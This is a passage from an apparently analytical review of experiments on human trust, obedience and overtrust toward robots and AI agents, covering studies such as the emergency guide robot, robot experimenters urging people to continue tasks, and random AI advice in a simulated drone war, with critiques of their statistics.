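If Chen is right, this can lead to overtrust, because a friendly voice is no evidence that a company stores recordings securely. But a survey can't establish that the voice caused people to worry less. Worrying about eavesdropping may make people enjoy their assistants less, and enjoying talking to a device may make people think of it as more human. The survey also missed people who were too worried to use a voice assistant. A much better test would be to randomly give people a natural or a robotic voice for a few weeks, then check which privacy settings they chose.

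Perceiving less risk isn't always a mistake, either. If someone wrongly believes that their assistant sends every conversation to the police, worrying less would make their view of the risk more accurate.

### When an AI talks about its feelings

Language models make it easy to build an assistant that talks as if it had feelings. Jang and colleagues call this internal human likeness, and they call humanlike looks external human likeness. They tested both with 193 university students, who each had one short, scripted session with an AI counsellor. The counsellor looked either machinelike or humanlike. It said nothing about itself, shared a little, or described deep emotions of its own.

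The effect of these disclosures depended on the counsellor's looks. Students generally rated the humanlike counsellor more highly as it revealed more. With the machinelike one, intimacy and social presence were highest when it revealed a little and fell when it revealed deep emotions. Trust moved in the same direction.

The deeper disclosures made the machinelike counsellor seem less human to students, and this statistically accounted for some of the loss of trust. Students didn't rate the deeper disclosures as more inappropriate, which suggests they didn't lose trust simply because they thought a counsellor shouldn't talk about its own problems.

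Jang and colleagues describe the pattern as similar to an uncanny valley, but that last finding doesn't fit the usual explanation of that effect very well. If students had been uneasy because a machine seemed to have feelings, the disclosures should have made it seem more human. Perhaps the students didn't believe them, since an obviously mechanical counsellor that describes its deepest fears may remind people that someone wrote the script.

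The result needs replication, particularly for trust. Each of the six versions of the counsellor had about 32 students, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions only if d is about 0.7 or more. The researchers predicted that disclosure and looks would interact, but they didn't predict how. A brief scripted session is also very different from months of conversation with an assistant that remembers what its user has said.

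### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Human likeness may matter most when something goes wrong. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested this with the robot Pepper in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and made small sounds of agreement. The other half met a Pepper that said the same things but stood still, so the robots differed only in behaviour.

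In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each man made some small talk, then chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. He then ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could change his ranking. Each man did this three times with different material. The first two rounds went smoothly, but in the third Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its choices. A hidden operator controlled the robot throughout.

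After the errors, Pepper's influence on the men's choices fell by more than half, and trust dropped sharply. The researchers also measured brain activity with a forehead sensor and tested saliva for oxytocin, a hormone often associated with bonding. Oxytocin rose during the errors. Among men who met the expressive robot, those with more oxytocin trusted it less and followed its suggestions less often. Topoglu and colleagues think the hormone may make people more alert to a partner who breaks social rules.

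They conclude that expressive design can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that errors damage trust at all. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, reports that errors damaged trust and reduced influence whether or not the robot was expressive. The clearest differences between the expressive and non-expressive robots were in people's brain activity and in how closely their trust was linked to their behaviour.

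The proposed chain from brain activity to oxytocin to lower trust and less influence came from an exploratory analysis. With about 25 men in each group, a correlation must be at least about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the reported links are probably exaggerated. Correlations also can't show that oxytocin caused the distrust. The errors always came in the last round of the main sequence, when the men may have been tired or bored. However, additional analyses with a varied order found small effects in the same direction.

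Pepper's influence may also have fallen in the last round because the robot gave bad reasons, which should persuade people less whatever they think of the speaker. To separate this from a loss of trust, the researchers could have had Pepper give good reasons again in a fourth round and measured whether the men still resisted them.

Jang and colleagues cite earlier research with the opposite result, in which people kept more of their trust in an agent that made mistakes if it was humanlike. The effect may depend on the kind of mistake. People might forgive a humanlike assistant for a wrong answer, since humans make mistakes too, but resent one that keeps interrupting them.

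Friendly behaviour doesn't seem to make up for poor performance. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (2026), which used robots without humanlike bodies, people trusted robots least when they behaved incorrectly. Politeness made at most a marginal difference to trust in one of the two robots. Xu and colleagues' data include a study of 81 people that varied both Pepper's errors and the warmth of its language. Avoiding errors raised trust by about d = 0.70, while warm language raised it by about 0.30, which isn't statistically significant in a sample of that size. If the two effects add up, people would trust a cold Pepper that works properly more than a warm one that makes mistakes.

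## Physical presence, authority and obedience

Xu and colleagues found that humanlike design raised trust more when the robot was physically present, but they pooled only self-reported trust. Their finding therefore doesn't show whether people are also more likely to do what a robot asks when it is in the room. If they are, experiments with pictures, videos and phone calls will underestimate how much influence robots have in hospitals, schools and workplaces.

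### What a body in the room adds

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues (2011), in which a humanoid robot instructed participants to move books. Some participants were in the room with the robot, and others saw it on a live video feed. Most of the instructions were ordinary, but one was to put a pile of textbooks in a rubbish bin.

People readily greeted the robot and followed its ordinary instructions in both versions. When the robot was physically present, they were more likely to carry out the unusual request, kept further away from the robot, and reported a more positive interaction.

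The researchers tested whether people watching a flat screen ignored the request because they couldn't tell where the robot was pointing and weren't sure they had understood it. They added three-dimensional information to the video to make the gestures clearer, and the difference remained.

Throwing away good books is close to deference as defined earlier, because most people would think it was a mistake. It isn't clear why the robot's physical presence made participants more willing to do it. They may have felt that ignoring a robot in front of them would be rude, or assumed that researchers who put a robot and a bin in the same room had planned the request. Participants may have kept extra distance from the robot because they saw it as a social being, or because they were avoiding machinery that might hit them.

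*The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, concludes that robots were more persuasive when they shared a room with the user than when they appeared on a screen. The survey assessed the direction of the effects but didn't average their sizes, so it doesn't establish how large the advantage is. In a 2008 experiment by Kiesler, Powers and colleagues, people who got health advice from a robot in the room were more likely to choose a healthy snack than people who got it from a robot on video or an on-screen character.

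The experiment in *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* helps separate the effect of a robot's body from that of its words. Its 100 participants solved puzzles. Some got no advice, some got random advice from a robot, and the rest got personalised advice from the robot's voice alone, a video of the robot or the robot itself. People learned more with the robot in the room. But each group had only about 20 people, so the true advantage may well be smaller than the observed one.

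### Gaze, gesture and distance

A robot in the room can also use its body to persuade. Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012), in *Designing persuasive robots*, had a humanlike robot make suggestions with vocal cues, bodily cues, both or neither. The bodily cues included looking at the person, gesturing and moving closer. People complied significantly more when the robot used nonverbal cues, and bodily cues worked better than vocal ones.

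This could explain part of the advantage of physical presence, since a gesture or a step forward is easier to notice in person than on a small screen. But Chidambaram and colleagues combined several bodily cues, so their comparison can't show whether gaze, gesture or distance had the largest effect. Distance may not have mattered much, since standing closer to the robot in the Boston museum had no overall effect on donations.

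### Do people see a present robot differently?

If physical presence makes people more compliant, one might expect them to see a present robot as more humanlike or more of a companion. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, looked for this in experiments that compared a physical robot with a version of it on a screen or in virtual reality. They pooled three outcomes: anthropomorphism, social presence and engagement, meaning how far people wanted to keep interacting. Negative correlations appear to favour the physical robot:

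| Outcome | Comparisons | People | Average r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | 642 | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.15 |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 |

None of these averages differs significantly from zero. Esterwood and colleagues take this as evidence that virtual and physical robots are roughly equivalent, and conclude that virtual robots are a viable alternative in research. But a correlation of −0.41 converts to d = −0.9, so the intervals for social presence and engagement are compatible with either no advantage or a large advantage for physical robots. The evidence for equivalence is better for anthropomorphism, where the interval excludes differences larger than about d = 0.37.

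The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain. Between 64% and 79% of that variation seems to reflect real differences between the studies, such as the task or the robot. Presence could therefore matter a lot in some settings even if the average effect is zero.

More importantly, none of the three outcomes measures compliance. Esterwood and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and others in which physical robots had an advantage on objective measures, such as behaviour, but not on subjective ones. Esterwood and colleagues' own analysis of engagement included five objective results, which averaged r = −0.17, with an interval (−0.61 to 0.26) too wide to confirm or contradict the earlier finding. People could plausibly comply more with a robot in the room without describing it differently in a questionnaire.

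### Continuing a dull task

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, a scientist told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. Whenever a participant hesitated, the scientist used a fixed series of prompts, beginning with a polite request to continue and ending with the claim that the participant had no other choice.

Robot researchers have kept the prompts from Milgram's obedience experiments but replaced the shocks with tedious tasks. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) compared a robot experimenter with a human one. The main task was to rename files by hand, changing "jpg" to "png", for up to 80 minutes. According to UM Today's *Aye, robot* (2014), participants also sang at different pitches and clicked repeatedly on an icon.

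The human experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The robot was a NAO called Jim, 58 cm tall with a childlike voice. The researchers introduced it as having advanced artificial intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that a hidden operator controlled it. The researchers told participants that Jim needed time to think, and its chest light blinked while the operator chose a reply.

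Participants heard twice that they could quit at any time. If they tried to, the experimenter asked them to continue because the study needed more data. The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) lists the four prompts, the last of which was "The experiment requires that you continue." The prompts restarted the next time someone tried to stop, and the task ended early only after repeated objections.

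Of the participants who worked under the robot, 46% continued for the full 80 minutes despite having said they wanted to stop, compared with 86% of those who worked under the human. The researchers had expected people to more or less ignore the robot. The human was still nearly twice as effective, so UM Today was wrong to summarise the result as people obeying robots as predictably as humans.

The percentages are uncertain because the groups were small. They are consistent with 6 people out of 13 and 12 out of 14, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 71% for the robot. The study also had no comparison group that renamed files without being urged to continue. Some people would probably have stayed anyway, because they had volunteered to help with research and didn't want to spoil it.

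People's behavior during the task is at least as informative as the percentages. Many argued with the robot or tried to avoid the work before reluctantly obeying. When the robot asked for something unusual, some assumed it was malfunctioning. Others seemed to regard a person, not the robot, as the real authority. If so, they were obeying the university through the robot.

The same laboratory then ran a series of related experiments, reported in *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016). They compared a robot experimenter with a human, a robot that participants knew a person was controlling, and robots with different bodies. About half the participants again continued at the robot's urging after saying they wanted to stop.

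Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no effect on obedience from the robot's body or from whether it seemed to act by itself. They suggest that obedience depends more on whether people see the robot as having authority, but they offer this only as a possibility, after failing to find the effects they were looking for. Their explanation fits the idea that the robot's authority came from the experiment, since a robot of any shape can be in charge of a study.

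### Ten more minutes of practice

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on whether a robot's body affects obedience. Participants searched grainy radar images for four types of hostile vehicle among similar-looking decoys. A coach called Alex gave feedback after each image. Participants could practise until they felt ready for a test, but there was no test.

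The researchers told participants that the pass mark was 850 points. After every 25 images, participants saw a made-up score slightly above it, so they had good reason to think they were ready. The first four times they pressed a button to move on to the test, the coach urged them to keep practising. The first prompt was a polite request. By the fourth, the coach admitted that their performance was sufficient but said it was "absolutely essential" that they continue. The fifth press ended the session.

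Haring and colleagues measured compliance as the time between the first press and the fifth. In Study 1, the coach was a woman, a NAO or a modified Roomba with a camera on top, and was either in the room or on live video. There were 60 participants, ten for each combination. Study 2 used 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy and added Baxter, which stood about 1.8 metres tall. All the coaches in Study 2 were in the room. The average times were:

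| Coach | Human likeness (ABOT, 0 to 100) | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 1,292 seconds | 1,656 seconds |
| NAO | 46 | 574 seconds | 527 seconds |
| Baxter | 27 | – | 469 seconds |
| Modified Roomba | 0.4 | 588 seconds | 685 seconds |

People kept practising for roughly ten minutes when a robot urged them to continue, and more than twice as long when a human did. The differences were very large (d between 1.4 and 2.3). The human coach followed the same script as the robots and ignored any question it didn't cover, so her advantage didn't come from better arguments or friendlier conversation.

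The robots' looks seemed to make little difference. In Study 1, people complied with the Roomba for 13 seconds longer than with NAO, which is d = 0.03. To see how much this rules out, we can calculate an approximate confidence interval:

95% interval = d ± 1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 20 people per robot, the 95% confidence interval is 0.03 ± 1.96 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.03 ± 0.62, or about −0.6 to 0.65. That range runs from people practising about four minutes longer with NAO to nearly five minutes longer with the Roomba. Study 1 alone therefore doesn't rule out a moderate effect of human likeness in either direction.

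In Study 2, the cadets complied longer with the Roomba than with NAO (d = 0.42), but the difference wasn't significant. Averaging the two studies, with more weight on the larger one, gives a difference of about 0.24 in the Roomba's favour, with a 95% interval from 0.66 in the Roomba's favour to 0.17 in NAO's. A moderate advantage for NAO's humanlike body therefore looks unlikely, at least in this task.

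Greater height didn't make people more obedient either. Haring and colleagues had wondered whether NAO and the Roomba were too small and cute to be obeyed, but people gave up soonest with Baxter, the tallest of the three.

These comparisons test the effect of appearance, because the robots spoke the same words in the same synthetic voice. The Roomba also turned its camera towards the screen and back to the participant, as NAO did with its head. Xu and colleagues found that appearance affected trust less than any other humanlike feature, so a robot that spoke or behaved more like a person might have done better.

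#### Coaches in the room and on video

Study 1 also tested physical presence. People complied for 936 seconds with a coach in the room and 700 seconds with one on video (p = 0.054). The difference became just significant when the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised before first asking to stop (p = 0.047). But presence had no significant effect on how many images people examined (p = 0.18).

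Haring and colleagues call this effect weak, but "uncertain" would be more accurate. Four extra minutes is about d = 0.4, close to a medium effect. The average also includes the human coach, a woman. Only ten people were tested for each combination of coach and setting, too few to tell whether presence made the robots more effective or mainly made the woman harder to refuse.

#### What the ten minutes measure

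The experiment doesn't show that the robots caused all ten minutes of practice because, as in the file-renaming experiment, there was no group without a coach. Some participants may have kept practising because they wanted to pass the test. The first four presses of the button also didn't end the practice, so someone who thought they couldn't stop might have carried on without feeling any obligation to the robot. Two participants coached by the Roomba pressed the button five times in a row and got a compliance time of zero.

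Study 1 may also understate how long people would have obeyed, because the researchers excluded seven people who hadn't finished within an hour, and these could have been some of the most obedient. If most of them had the human coach, the true gap between the human and the robots was larger than the one in the table.

Those who stayed kept working properly. Their accuracy didn't depend on the coach in either study, and the cadets spent longer on each image with NAO than with the human. In Study 1, though, some participants talked back to the robot, occasionally in strong language. In interviews afterwards, several complained that the coaches' feedback hadn't helped them learn, which may have weakened the robots' authority.

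#### Military cadets

The cadets had completed at least boot camp, and Haring and colleagues thought this might make them more obedient. But average compliance with the robots was almost the same in both studies, at 581 seconds for the civilians and 561 for the cadets.

The cadets stayed about six minutes longer for the human coach than the civilians did. The cadets' coach was a fourth-year cadet, and most of the participants she coached were probably freshmen, so she may have outranked them. Perhaps military training makes people more obedient to a superior but doesn't affect how they treat a machine without a rank. However, the researchers didn't test the difference between the studies. The studies also used different women as human coaches, and half the civilians with a human coach saw her only on video.

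### A robot in charge persuades less

The robot had some authority in all the experiments above, so they can't show whether authority made it more influential. Saunderson and Nejat (2021) tested this in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*. They distinguish formal authority, which comes from a role such as teacher or boss, from real authority, which comes from controlling things people want, such as money.

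The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes a study in which 32 people did simple tasks, such as memorising and recalling a sequence of items, with help from the humanoid robot Pepper. For some participants, Pepper was the experimenter and no other human was involved. For the others, the researcher Saunderson was the experimenter and Pepper was more like a peer. The study also varied whether Pepper controlled financial rewards and penalties.

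Hopkin reports in *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* that Pepper was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority figure. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* adds that when Pepper was in charge, it persuaded only about 25% of men and 45% of women. Saunderson suggests that men may have felt threatened by a robot with authority, and cites a review of 70 studies in which men tended to be more defiant towards authority figures. He calls this explanation speculative, and I think he is right, because if the groups were equal in size, only about eight men and eight women interacted with Pepper as an authority figure.

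The comparison is also flawed because making Pepper the experimenter removed the human experimenter from the session. People may have listened to the peer version because the researcher in the room seemed to vouch for it, or because they didn't want to look uncooperative in front of him. The museum study in Boston found that onlookers can matter a great deal. A cleaner test would keep a human in the room in both versions and change only the robot's role.

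### Going along with a group of robots

People can also defer without anyone giving them an order. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, participants judged the length of lines after several other people had all given the same wrong answer, and many went along with the group. Psychologists distinguish between informational influence, in which people conform because they think the others may be right, and normative influence, in which they conform because they want to fit in.

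Vollmer and colleagues (2018) repeated Asch's line-matching experiment with a group of small humanoid robots. Adults conformed to a group of humans but resisted the robots, while children aged seven to nine conformed to the robots. The correct answers are obvious, so adults have little reason to think the group knows better, and any pressure they feel to conform is mostly normative. The result suggests that adults don't much mind disagreeing with a group of robots. Children may mind more, or they may be more willing to believe that a robot can see something they can't.

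Salomons and colleagues (2018) found that adults conform to robots when there is no obvious answer. Thirty people played a game in which they gave an initial answer and then a final one. In between, some of them saw what a group of robots had chosen. Those who saw the robots' choices switched to them 29% of the time, while those who didn't see them switched to the same answers 6% of the time.

Given that 6% baseline, the robots' answers caused about 23 percentage points of the switching. The obedience experiments lack such a baseline. The two studies are compatible, since adults may ignore a robot that contradicts what they can see but treat it as a useful second opinion when they are unsure.

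How certain a robot seems can also affect how often people agree with it. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, had 40 Swedish high-school students discuss true-or-false questions about electric circuits with the robot Furhat. On some questions, Furhat spoke faster, looked straight at the student and said it was convinced. On others, it hesitated, tilted its head and said it might be wrong. Students ended up agreeing with it 94.4% of the time when it seemed certain, 82.6% when it was neutral and 71.4% when it seemed uncertain.

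The robot was right on every question in that comparison, so many students would have agreed with it anyway. The gap between the certain and uncertain versions is therefore more informative than the high percentages. That gap isn't a sign of overtrust, because it is sensible to rely less on an adviser who admits to being unsure. The danger is that designers can make a robot look certain whether or not it has good grounds for its answer.

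### Why people obey robots but resist their authority

The obedience experiments and Saunderson and Nejat's result both fit the view that people grant robots some authority, but much less than they grant humans. About half the participants in Manitoba kept renaming files because a robot in charge told them to, yet Pepper lost influence when it was in charge. These results seem to conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. The obedience experiments compared a robot in charge with a human in charge, and people obeyed the robot much less. Saunderson and Nejat compared a robot in charge with a robot that wasn't.

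The memory task was also easier to resist than the file-renaming task. Someone who is already renaming files can obey by carrying on, but to stop they have to refuse several times and perhaps argue. Someone who has just recalled a sequence of items can resist by sticking to their answer, and has to change their mind to comply. Similarly, a patient might complain but still do ten more repetitions when a physiotherapy robot tells her to, yet trust her own memory when it later tells her she has misremembered her dose of painkillers.

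This would also explain why obedience and resentment occur together. People in Manitoba argued with Jim but kept working, and some of Haring and colleagues' participants swore at their coach but kept examining images carefully. A robot with authority may therefore keep people working on a task while making them less inclined to believe what it says.

Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. One test would be to repeat Haring and colleagues' experiment with a robot that is a fellow trainee and suggests doing another 25 images together. If people stayed longer with the trainee than with the coach, then authority reduces a robot's influence even over whether people continue, and the ten minutes were mostly due to the experiment itself. If they left sooner, then authority helps a robot keep people working and backfires only when the robot tries to change their minds.

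## Following a robot that is wrong

Participants in the obedience experiments lost little more than time, but deferring to a robot that is wrong can harm people, for example if a guide robot sends them towards a blocked room during a fire. Ethics boards won't let researchers put people in such danger, so experiments on overtrust have used artificial smoke, an imaginary cat, a fictional friend's home and a simulated drone war.

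### The emergency guide robot

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot during a fire alarm minutes after seeing it perform badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", as it led each participant to a conference room. The robot went straight there for half of the 26 participants, but for the other half it first entered the wrong room and circled twice.

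Participants then sat in the conference room with the door closed, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Nobody had told them to expect an emergency. While they were in the room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs. Its white arms pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the door they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

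All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, points out in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that people tend to leave a building through the door they entered, so the robot seems to have overcome a strong habit. But 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate as low as 75%, so the earlier mistakes could have put off a modest share of people without this showing up in such a small sample.

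Following the robot also may not have been a mistake, because smoke filled the hallway through which participants had arrived and they had no particular reason to think the back exit was unsafe. The follow-up tests, with 16 more people, are more revealing. In some of them, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. In others, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room blocked by furniture during the emergency itself.

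R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives Robinette's totals for all 42 participants: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed, the five who didn't must have been in the follow-up tests. Even when the robot pointed to the dark room, most of the participants, of whom there were only six, did not leave by the safe route. This is the study's clearest sign of overtrust, because participants could see that something was wrong with the robot's directions.

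The robot looked more like a moving sign than a person, and its arms were there to point. According to Wagner, the team had tested designs with 368 people and found that arms conveyed directions clearly, whereas the robot's movement alone did not. So people can overtrust a machine that has no humanlike face or body, and removing those features from a guide robot wouldn't solve the problem. The experiment can't show whether more people would follow a humanlike robot, because 26 out of 26 followed this one. The robot's label may have mattered more than its looks. Georgia Tech reports that the researchers guessed participants saw the robot as an authority figure, and the words "Emergency Guide" written on it would suggest authority in a fire.

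### Did people follow because they felt safe?

One objection is that participants knew a university wouldn't put them in real danger. Some told the researchers that they saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger, and others dismissed the risk as part of the experiment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers raised, including that people followed the robot to be polite or because they thought they had to in order to finish the study.

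If so, the experiment measured compliance but not trust, since trust requires having something to lose. Asking participants afterwards doesn't settle whether they trusted the robot. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner (2018) reports that 81% said following the robot meant they trusted it, but he thinks they inferred this from what they had just done.

Feeling safe can't be the whole explanation, because people in the same team's earlier online experiments were even safer and behaved differently. They steered a character through a maze and could choose a robot guide. In one version, the character would die unless it got out in time, and decisions to use the robot fell by 50% after it had guided participants badly once. In another version, a fast exit earned a bonus of up to $1, and those decisions fell by only 30%, although people still reported losing trust. Some kept using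 a robot they distrusted because they thought it was better than no guide.

People at a keyboard, who faced no real danger, abandoned a bad robot much more quickly than people standing in a smoky hallway. Social pressure may have made people in the live situation more compliant, since it is easier to reject a robot with a click than to walk away from one while researchers may be watching. Attention may also explain the difference. Few participants in the hallway noticed the exit sign, and many focused almost entirely on the robot. Wagner suggests that adrenaline may make people fix on the most obvious route. If they didn't realise they had an alternative, they didn't consider whether the robot was reliable.

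In a later experiment, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), 112 unsuspecting people, alone or in groups, heard a smoke alarm, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. This makes it less likely that the 2016 result was due to chance in a small sample. But these people were also taking part in a robot experiment when the alarm went off, and following a robot that offers to help is overtrust only if there is some reason to doubt it.

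Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, got a different result in a university library. Students followed a robot that carried parcels, and at the end of one route it stopped in front of a door marked as an alarmed emergency exit. Nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited for a minute. When it nudged the door, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to report it.

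The robot only beeped, and participants weren't sure what it wanted, so this isn't strong evidence that people resist bad instructions. One participant said they had been waiting for a signal to open the door. The result does suggest that people need a clear instruction before they will do something odd for a robot. The guide robot in the smoke gave a very clear one with its lit arms.

### Letters, orange juice and a laptop

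*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) studied overtrust outside an emergency. Forty people, aged 19 to 60, each visited a house at the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, so a home robot received them instead. The robot worked properly in one condition, but in the other it sometimes drove in the wrong direction and carried out the wrong command.

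The robot then made four odd requests. It asked the visitor to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in to the friend's account with a password it provided. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and trustworthy than one that worked properly, but they were about as willing to do what it asked.

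University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4% of participants followed the instructions. That figure probably counts requests rather than people, because it matches 143 out of 160 requests but no whole number of people out of 40. According to Washburn and colleagues, 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice. That would mean people followed 116 of the 120 other requests, or about 97%. The difference makes sense because juice poured into a plant can't be taken back out, unlike letters thrown in a bin. Salem and colleagues also found that whether an action could be undone affected people's willingness to do it.

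So people did use some judgement, but more about the action than about the robot. The evidence that the robot's faults made no difference is weaker than it sounds. When nearly everyone agrees to a request, a difference has little room to appear. The juice request left more room, but with about 20 people per group, the study could have missed a drop of almost 30 percentage points.

In a second paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues sorted participants' explanations into categories that could overlap. Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) said, in effect, that they were just following instructions. Eight (20%) mentioned that they were in an experiment, and the true number may be higher because nobody asked them directly. Six (15%) expressed regret. Some regarded the robot as an extension of the researcher, and some of the people renaming files in Manitoba seemed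 to see their robot the same way.

The "friend" didn't exist, so participants may have assumed, correctly, that no one would miss the letters. The study shows that people who distrust a robot may still do strange things for it when they think someone responsible is in charge of it. It is much less clear whether they would do the same in a real friend's home.

### Random advice about drone strikes

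Neither experiment measured how much accuracy people lose by following a robot that is wrong. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, using a simulated drone war. To make participants take it seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They told participants that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire at anyone wasn't a safe choice.

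In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or ally and rate their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decisions were theirs. It didn't tell them that it disagreed in half the rounds regardless of the right answer.

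| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 Americans online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Switched answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98% of the time, so almost all the switching happened when it disagreed. People were less willing to switch from "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the robot could talk them out of a strike more easily than into one.

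#### What the switching cost

Because there are only two possible answers, switching makes a right answer wrong and a wrong answer right. Suppose a share p of first answers are correct, the robot disagrees at random, and people switch in a share s of disagreements, whether they were right or not. After a disagreement, they are correct if they were right and stayed or were wrong and switched:

accuracy = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s = p − (2p − 1)s

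If 70% of first answers are correct, final accuracy is 0.7 − 0.4s, where s is the share of answers a person switches. Each extra ten percentage points of switching lowers accuracy by four points. Accuracy is 70% for someone who never switches, 50% for someone who switches half the time, and 30% for someone who always does.

With the actual figures, the formula gives an accuracy of 46.3% for Experiment 1 and 44.8% for Experiment 2. Holbrook and colleagues report 53.8% and 41.3%. The formula's result for Experiment 1 is too low because it doesn't account for people switching more often when their first answer was wrong. If they switched 53% of the time when their first answer was right and 72% of the time when it was wrong, both the overall switching rate and the accuracy would match the published figures.

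The same explanation fails for Experiment 2. Accuracy would have fallen to 41.3% only if people had switched more often when they were right, and Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite. The published figures for that experiment seem inconsistent, unless they come from slightly different sets of rounds. On either calculation, random advice lowered people's accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points when the robot disagreed. Since it disagreed in half the rounds, the loss over the whole task was about half as large.

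#### Was it unreasonable to listen?

Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust, and it fits the usual definition because people relied on a robot whose advice was useless. But participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right. If the robot had been as accurate as they were, with independent errors, either answer would have been equally likely to be correct after a disagreement, and switching would not have made them less accurate. If the robot had been more accurate, they should have switched whenever they disagreed.

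Twelve rounds were too few for participants to tell from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, though the researchers suggest they might have inferred this. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with someone who was right 70% of the time in about a third of rounds, and in about one in five sets of 12 rounds it would disagree at least six times. The experiment shows that people assume an unknown robot is competent. That assumption becomes dangerous if the robot is not competent and nobody finds out, which can easily happen in war.

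#### Presence and human likeness

In Experiment 1, the robot was RoboThespian, a humanoid 1.75 metres tall with moving limbs and a projected face. About half the participants sat two metres from it, and the rest saw an animated version projected at the same height. Physical presence had no significant effect on switching, on decisions to fire or on confidence. By contrast, in the experiment on throwing away books, people were more likely to do so for a robot in the room.

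The confidence interval for switching is wide, however (roughly d = −0.8 to 0.7 after conversion), and rules out only a very large effect of presence. The life-sized projection may also have seemed nearly as present as the real robot, so the comparison provides little evidence about a face on a phone.

Experiment 2 varied how humanlike the robot was. People switched 67.9% of the time when the animated humanoid disagreed with them, 68.9% when a plain machine with cameras spoke the same words, and 65.1% when that machine showed its verdict in a text box during the task. Both spoken versions differed significantly from the text-box version, but the differences were small, and the humanoid body added nothing to the effect of speech. This fits the pooled finding that language affects trust more than appearance does.

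By the formula, three or four extra points of switching lower accuracy after a disagreement by about one point, compared with the 20 points that people lost by listening at all. Even the text-box machine had explained the task aloud at the start, so the comparison may understate the effect of a voice. Holbrook and colleagues argue that a small effect still matters when the decisions are about killing people. That is fair, but replacing a talking humanoid with a text box would leave nearly all of the accuracy loss in place.

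### How overtrust grows with experience

Participants in all these experiments had just met the robot. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach simulated longer use by asking 110 people to imagine going on safari for 28 days and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. Each day, participants chose between a safari, shown as an interesting video, and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks and then failed on three days in a row.

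Trust rose from 5.0 out of 10 at the start to 7.8 after the third week. The cat could survive two and a half days without food, so checking every other day would have kept it safe. People checked almost that often in the first week, 3.2 times, but only 2.3 times in the third. In the end, 58.2% of the cats died, and trust then fell to 3.4.

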